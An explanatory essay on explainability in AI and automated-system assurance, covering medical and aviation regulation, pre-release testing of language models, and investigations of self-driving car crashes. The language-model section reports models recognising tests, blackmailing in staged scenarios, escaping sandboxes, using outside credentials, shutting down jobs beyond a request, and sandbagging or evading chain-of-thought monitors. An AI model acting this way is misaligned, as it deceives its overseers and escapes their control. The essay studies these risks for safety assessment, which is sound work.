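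In an assurance case, a developer has to attach a chart of attributions to a specific claim. One advantage is that a reviewer can then see how much of the claim the chart supports, which matters because a colourful chart can look impressive by itself.

### What aviation and medical-device regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by audience. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, while operational explainability is for people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

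Suppose a system advises a pilot to divert to another airport. The pilot has seconds or minutes to decide and may only need to know that the fuel will not last to the original destination. An engineer checking the system before release needs to know which inputs drive its advice across thousands of simulated flights. An investigator needs recordings of what the system received and displayed on one flight. The pilot's message would be too brief for the engineer or the investigator, and the pilot would have no time to use their detailed records. Distinguishing these needs helps keep developers from giving everyone the same explanation.

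Medical-device regulators put more weight on evidence of performance. Jia and colleagues drew on proposals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an international forum of regulators to set three objectives: the model must perform well, its software must work correctly and repeatably, and its output must be clinically meaningful for its intended use. They see no role for explanations in checking the software. For the last objective, clinicians can judge whether the model's most important features make medical sense.

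In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Because of that qualifier, a manufacturer can follow the principles without being able to explain how the device reaches its outputs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the model and its data, and for results in relevant groups of patients.

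Explanations have a more direct legal effect on some software that advises US clinicians. Since 2016, such software has been exempt from device regulation, and so from FDA review before release, if it meets certain conditions. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The review requirement rests on the assumption that clinicians who see the reasons will notice when they are bad. The experiments in the previous section give little support for that assumption.

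### Should validation replace explanations?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, is the best-known case against relying on explanations in medicine. They argue that current methods cannot tell a doctor whether to trust a prediction for a particular patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant in the same place. They want developers to validate models thoroughly, at the original hospital and elsewhere, and oppose making explanations a condition for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

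In 2025, the FDA authorised Clairity Breast, which estimates from an ordinary screening mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer in the next five years. Because it is meant to find risk in images that may look normal to a radiologist, an explanation that highlighted part of the image would be hard for anyone to judge. A developer can instead test the estimates directly by running the model on old mammograms and comparing the results with what happened to the women over the following years.

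Validation at a second hospital would probably have missed the fault in the asthma case, because that hospital would also have given patients with asthma intensive care. A clinical trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed the fault, but only after patients had come to harm. DeGrave and colleagues add that some shortcuts work in several hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the test hospital, a network could use signs of a patient's sex to predict the disease and still do well in the external test.

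Validation also requires someone to choose what to test. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which form 1,035 pairs, and a hospital can't run a separate study for every combination. The curve for asthma showed Caruana and colleagues where to look, and saliency maps drew attention to the letters on the X-rays.

This reply answers only part of the objection. The external test showed that the X-ray models were unreliable before anyone looked at a map, and would have done so even if no map had revealed the cause. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help developers find faults and auditors examine a system as a whole. They object mainly to using explanations to reassure a doctor treating one patient, and the trial with biased models and heatmaps supports them on that point.

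*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. This position fits the evidence better than requiring explanations in every case. A doctor given a wrong estimate can still order another test, but no one checks an autonomous system's decision before it affects the patient.

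For a product like Clairity Breast, an assessor could use both approaches. Suppose an explanation suggested that the estimates depended partly on the brand of mammography machine. That could be harmless, or it could mean that clinics with many high-risk patients happened to own one brand. The assessor could then check whether the estimates were equally accurate for each brand, which a single overall accuracy figure would not show.

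## Assessing large language models before release

The developer of a mammogram model can check its estimates against patients' records, but the developer of a language model has nothing comparable, because people will use the model for tasks nobody has listed and the worst things it might do may not have happened yet. Assessors therefore test the model in staged situations. For example, they might give an agent access to a fictional company's email, including messages it could use to blackmail an executive, and watch what it does. AI companies publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

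A weakness of staged situations is that the model may process them differently from real ones. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model's text or activations indicate that it represents a situation as a test. If the model behaves well because it represents the situation this way, the good result depends on a kind of shortcut. A behavioural test can't easily reveal this, since the behaviour looks the same either way, but an explanation of the behaviour might.

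### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote that it might be in a test. For the system card, Anthropic tried to find out whether this awareness affected the model's behavior. Researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training and looked for those connected with evaluation awareness. They then inhibited these representations while the model worked through honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and longer simulated conversations.

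Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that certain features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to lead it into blackmail. This suggested that the model represented something artificial about the scene. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model wrote much less often that it was in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. In one set of scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

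Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had become more salient during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model did not mention it. A probe alone could not have shown this causal influence.

It still leaves some doubt about what they removed. A feature that responds to a staged email may respond to anything suspicious, and an assistant needs a signal like that to handle scams properly. Suppressing the feature could make a model less cautious as well as less likely to treat the situation as a test. If so, 8% would overstate how often the unmodified model would misbehave in a real situation that looked just like the staged one.

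The experiment changed how much weight the score of zero deserved, but it did not reverse the overall verdict. Transformer reports that even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5's behavior was at least as well aligned with its developer's intentions as that of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic responded to the same problem with less work for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, it explained that it would not report full results from a suite of tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it did not write so. The model's own text was enough to make the company discard this evidence. Readers learned that the test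 was unreliable, but not how the model would behave in such a situation.

### What the activations added for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model up to that time. Its developers already had a lot of bad behaviour to explain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an early version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about the exploit on public websites. Another time, a user asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down others as well.

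Actions like these could be mistakes or part of a plan that the model was concealing. To investigate, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card by hugobowne, reports that the researchers trained it on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They used gradients to find the features that most affected the output. Labels for the features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

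The Institute for Security and Technology mentions that features related to concealment and manipulation were active during some of the unwanted actions. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it is weaker evidence of a plan, because a feature that responds to stories about manipulation may also activate when a model merely processes a situation where manipulation is possible. Feature labels can also look sensible even when a network's weights are random, as experiments in an earlier section showed.

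The researchers could see the actions without looking at any activations. The internal evidence helped them interpret behaviour that was already concerning.

For test recognition, by contrast, the estimate required the model's activations and could not have come from its text alone. According to jc-aiwiki's anonymous notes on the card, Anthropic estimated that in roughly 29% of its main behavioural tests, the model internally represented the situation as a possible test without saying so in writing.

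A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all test transcripts, and never in the 29% where it represents the situation as a test. Its rate in the remaining 71% is then 2% / 0.71, or about 2.8%. If those transcripts resemble real use, the tests understate the problem by a factor of 1.4, a modest error. But the factor could be far larger if the model tends to recognise the scenarios with the most opportunity for harm, or if the method misses many cases where the model recognises a test. An assessor would therefore want the figure for each kind of scenario as well as the average.

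Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview before the model could act as an agent on internal systems, because its own staff use new models before customers do. The notes by jc-aiwiki describe about twelve lightweight checks running in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real requests from internal programmers. A day is long enough to run existing probes and feature detectors over many transcripts, but it leaves little time for people to work out an unfamiliar mechanism by hand.

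### Why Anthropic's risk rating rose

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analyses of the model's activations indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". As with the features in Mythos Preview, the analyses helped interpret actions that tests had already revealed, but the finding could still affect the remedy. If a model doesn't represent an action as forbidden, clearer instructions may help, but if it does and goes ahead anyway, the developer probably has to change its training.

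None of this changed Anthropic's main conclusion. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So incidents led to the higher rating, after researchers had spent months examining activations.

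Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low and referred readers to the company's August risk report for the full argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like an assurance case. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means a serious fault that affects behaviour across many situations and that nobody has found. Four narrower claims support it:

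- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a fault is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence bears mainly on the last of these claims, since Anthropic examines activations as part of its alignment assessment. Each of the four claims is weaker than the "very unlikely" conclusion they are meant to support together. That is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. But if a model behaves differently whenever it represents a situation as a test, the record of earlier models and the new assessment could both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may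 be more common than it believes.

In November 2026 the problem became harder to ignore. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. It had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep an agent away from other systems. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, the model could solve the task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

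| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful, but the drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, from about 700 scenarios to about 56. Yet Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The newer model may be more inclined to stay within its limits, or it may be better at recognising a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, but still rated the risk as low.

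Inhibiting the representations of a test in these scenarios, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would help separate the two possibilities. The improvement would be much more convincing if the rate stayed near 3%, but a rise to 20% would put most of the apparent progress since Mythos 5.1 in doubt.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he complains that such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then someone decides whether it adds up to a new level of risk. Someone still has to make that decision when the data includes a chart of activations. It would help if developers stated before the tests which findings about the model's internals would make them raise the rating or delay a release.

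### Amodei and Nanda on interpretability as a release test

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for models, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected such checks to become an important part of how companies test and release their most capable models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

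Amodei argued that training might produce a tendency to deceive that appears only in situations assessors never test, and that a capable model might conceal it in the situations they do test. Behavioural tests would then be weakest at finding the most serious faults. He also had some evidence that interpretability tools could find faults, because teams at Anthropic had recently used them with some success to audit a model with a planted objective. He suggested that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release.

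A few weeks later Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in effect replied with an essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable against a model that deceives its testers, but denies that looking inside the model solves the problem. Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and the features they find may be incomplete or wrongly labelled. Finding a representation connected with deception can be informative, but a release test needs evidence that deception is absent. Failing to find such a representation shows very little, because deception might be in the part the tools missed.

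Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, all of them fallible. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal tests miss 30%. If the failures are independent, both miss only 6%. But if the dangerous models that pass the behavioural tests also pass the internal tests, the combination could miss as many as 20%, the same as behavioural tests alone.

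The Claude assessments so far fit Nanda's position better. Activations helped researchers discount Sonnet 4.5's suspicious blackmail rate of zero and interpret actions that were already visible, but researchers did not rely on them to certify that any of these models was free of deception. Amodei's target date is still ahead, though, and he was right that internal evidence can answer a question that behavioural tests can barely address. Without the steering experiment, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail result would have looked perfect.

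Nanda's team has since proposed judging interpretability tools by whether they help with practical tasks of this kind, rather than by how completely they reverse-engineer a network. That would give assessors useful tools sooner, but success on the practice task may gradually stop predicting success on the real one. For example, a tool that suppresses every mention of a test would look effective even if the model still represented the test in some other way.

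### The chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has relied more heavily on a different kind of internal evidence, the reasoning text that its models write before they act. Another model, the monitor, reads this text and flags signs of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll cheat on this test" before it cheats is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing this.

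On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra together with a *Safety overview* (2026), which described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. Astra could control the content of its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the technology site The Stack, OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability substantial in the system card and found it across most output lengths.

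The most worrying results came from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results don't show that Astra does either without being told to, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

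OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It argues that a model can do a simple task without writing anything down, but has to write out the intermediate steps of a complicated one, which a monitor can read. This inference depends on whether the tests can detect hidden reasoning, and on how much a model can work out before it writes the next word.

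The company's two findings are harder to separate than its summary suggests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor depends on the chain of thought, a model that writes less about its misbehaviour will look better behaved. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90. Forty-five flags for Astra could then mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 90% of cases, or that it misbehaved 90 times and the monitor caught only half.

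OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations make the second reading less likely, to the extent that they score actions rather than reasoning. A more direct check would be for people to examine all of Astra's actions in a sample of tasks, including tasks that were not flagged.

OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability, but concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. The company added misalignment monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. This extends monitoring to more conversations but does not make the reasoning in any of them more informative.

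Some of the outside concern was about Astra's design. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. It can therefore do more of its computation without writing it out in words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, not necessarily by the effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further in this direction even if OpenAI did not. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

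The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Most alignment scores were similar for the two models. Mowshowitz argues that this is bad news, because tests become more misleading as models recognise more of them. He adds that, at least for now, monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

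A readable chain of thought is still useful for investigation because, as the planted-hint experiments showed, it often reveals influences that the final answer leaves out. But a chain of thought that shows no sign of a problem is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Safety cases before training continues

All these assessments examine a model that already exists, but a model can do harm while its developer is still training it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, the kind of structured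 argument the previous section described for medical systems. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour at each level of capability.

This use of safety cases differs from the traditional one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. A good safety case for a training run could show that the model is unlikely to escape without showing whether a hospital or a bank should use it.

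The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures that would affect the evidence available for explanations:

- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further work.
- The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its chain of thought.
- Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards, for example in storage that permits each record to be written only once.
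- A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run that looks dangerous.

The rule about graders helps keep the model's reasoning faithful. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, training could teach the model to stop mentioning it, and the cheating might continue. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes that direct pressure.

The threshold for test recognition could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer blocks a run if the model mentions a test in more than 10% of transcripts. The easiest way to get below 10% may be to train the model not to write about tests, which would make the problem harder to see without changing how the model behaves when tested. A measure based on activations is less vulnerable to this, as long as the developer does not train on that measure too. The best evidence would come from an experiment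 that changes whether the model recognises a test and checks whether its behaviour also changes.

If developers enforce such a threshold, internal evidence alone could stop a training run, a much larger role than it has had in the decisions described so far. OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, appears to have been based on the model's behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

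According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, along with a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, divides OpenAI's evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It discusses evaluation awareness under fixed tests, when considering whether test results hold outside the test. It has no separate heading for examining a model's activations, although an adversarial audit could include this.

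### What outside assessors can check

A company that reports reassuring evidence from a model's activations asks readers to trust its choice of tool, its labels for the features and its selection of examples. Outsiders can repeat a behavioural test with ordinary access to the model, but they need its weights to repeat a steering experiment and its training checkpoints to find out when a representation appeared.

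Anthropic gave three outside groups access to the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. According to Mowshowitz, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to judge dangerous abilities, but an explanation of its behaviour may not hold for the released model, because further training can change how a model represents a test.

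METR has also examined the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's response as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. An outside assessor can therefore agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its argument, and a reader who sees only that METR endorsed the rating would miss its questions about the methodology.

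On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four independent assessors that will work inside the company. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what an evaluation needs, the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of models during training.

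Apollo, which will have a team of six there for four months, is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim rests partly on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. After the results for GPT-6 Astra, the fourth claim most needs an independent check.

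The agreements also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

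Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The difference could matter especially for explanations. An employee who notices something odd in one training run can look at another, while an assessor whose access depends on what an agreed evaluation needs may first have to say why the other run is relevant.

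## Investigating vehicle accidents and disputed automated decisions

Accident investigators, like outside assessors, depend on the records that companies keep and share. The best-documented cases involve automated cars, which log what their sensors detect many times a second.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had to find out why neither the system nor the operator had braked in time.

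Uber gave the investigators its data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
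| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected her when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, so the sensors had not missed her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes the rules that turned each classification into a prediction. The system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It predicted no path for an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. The system also used an object's earlier positions to make predictions, but discarded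 them whenever the classification changed. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, and each reclassification discarded the evidence of that movement.

Even if the system had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if the classification stayed the same for long enough.

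The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber worried about false alarms, it had added a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the operator was supposed to act. The system did not alert her when the pause began. When it ended, even the hardest braking the system allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that situation.

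The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes, and a camera showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The investigators could reject her plausible explanation only because they had independent records. A model's chain of thought can also be plausible but false, so researchers have reason to test it against other evidence.

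The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also examined how Uber ran its testing. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which an explanation of the model would not have revealed. Managers seldom checked the videos of operators, although their checks had caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB attributed the lack of oversight and risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture. The contributing factors it listed also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

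### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

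Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The collision detection system used the positions of objects it had tracked just before impact to determine where the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after this side impact it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

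The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the system calculated that it still had to move. The taxi stopped when one wheel had turned differently from the others for long enough to register as a fault.

The taxi's system had stopped classifying the woman consistently before the impact. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement, because after a collision the system treats every object that isn't a vehicle as if it were a person. Someone who saw only the changing classifications, and remembered the Uber case, could easily have wrongly concluded that the taxi drove on because it no longer recognised a person.

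On Exponent's account, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map label had been correct. Exponent nevertheless calls the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor. Correcting either error alone would probably have prevented the movement, so that test can't justify ranking one above the other. The ranking makes more sense as a judgement about design. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that map errors are inevitable and that an automated car has to cope with them.

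Koopman also questions how the analysis treats the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because she landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact and people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. But Exponent also calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if its software had ordered braking when she landed, rather than about half a second later. These findings can both be true because the first compares the taxi with a human driver and the second with what its brakes could physically do. The explanation of an accident depends on what the vehicle is compared with, just as an attribution depends on its baseline.

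Koopman would start the explanation even earlier. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would have left the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman thinks the system should have treated this as a warning.

Cruise's account of the crash damaged the company more than the technical findings did. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In meetings with officials that day, staff intended to let a video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video fully and clearly. Because Cruise showed the video without explaining it, officials who did not notice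 the dragging could not ask about it. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Investigators of a single crash may not learn how often the same software fails. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents were likely, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

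The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases in which Waymo taxis had illegally passed its buses. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. The district had cameras on its buses, so it didn't need Waymo's logs to show that the violations had happened.

According to the district, five of the 19 incidents occurred after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem. Checking whether failures stop after a repair is a useful way to test the engineers' explanation of the fault. If the failures continue, either the explanation was incomplete or the repair did not work. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

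### Event recorders and the ethical black box

Ordinary cars have carried crash recorders for many years. US law defines an event data recorder as a device or function that records how a vehicle moves just before or during a crash (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, technical report for NHTSA, 2025). A typical record shows speed over time. US rules long required these recorders to keep only the last five seconds before a crash, but a rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds.

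In Tempe, a five-second record would have begun just after the radar first detected the woman. Even a much longer record would have shown only that the car kept going at about 44 mph, not how the system had classified her. The Volvo's own control modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data. The module that normally records what Volvo's safety systems do had no data on them, because Uber had switched those systems off.

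In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and autonomous systems, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, so investigators could find out what a machine had detected, what it had decided and how it had moved.

Uber's and Cruise's logs served much the same purpose, but the companies had designed them mainly for their own engineers. The NTSB relied on a playback that Uber supplied. Exponent examined the San Francisco crash frame by frame with Cruise's own program, Webviz, and interviewed Cruise's engineers to understand the results. A standard recorder that investigators could read themselves would make them less dependent on the company under investigation, but they would still need the company's design documents to interpret the data.

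Companies also have to decide what to record. If Uber had logged only the predicted paths, investigators would have seen the predictions switch between the woman standing still and moving along the next lane, but they might not have known that the predictions switched because the system reclassified her.

Investigators can never fill some gaps in the evidence. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but a forensic review could not conclusively establish which video Cruise had shown to California's motor vehicle department. After the Tempe crash, Uber did not give the operator a drug test, although its policy required one. The NTSB ruled out drug impairment based on a police specialist's examination that evening, which is weaker evidence than a blood test.

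Other facts are known but not public. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, describes Exponent's published analysis as heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the description of how the taxi detected objects and planned its movements. Outsiders can follow Exponent's conclusions about these systems but can't check most of the technical evidence.

### Replaying an accident with one factor changed

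A log records the order of events, but an earlier event may not have caused a later one. Investigators can test for a cause by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software with one factor changed. If the outcome changes, that factor made a difference in this case. The lender in earlier examples does the same when it reruns an application with lower debts.

Uber replayed the Tempe data with its software from September 2018. The company reported that the newer version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new version could handle the same situation, but the replay can't show which change would have saved her, because the new version kept an object's earlier positions after reclassification, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks and removed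 the one-second pause, among other changes.

Volvo simulated the crash with a single change, switching on its own emergency braking. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her speed and direction, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Both companies also had an interest in the results. Thatcham Research, a vehicle-safety organisation, provided a more independent check by driving the same model of Volvo towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

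Even a perfect replay can mislead investigators if they change only one factor at a time. If they had removed only Uber's one-second pause, the car still would not have braked hard, because a separate rule prevented hard braking when braking could not avoid the collision. If they had removed only that rule, the pause would have left 0.2 seconds for braking. Either change alone would have made little difference, so an investigator might have dismissed both the pause and the rule as unimportant.

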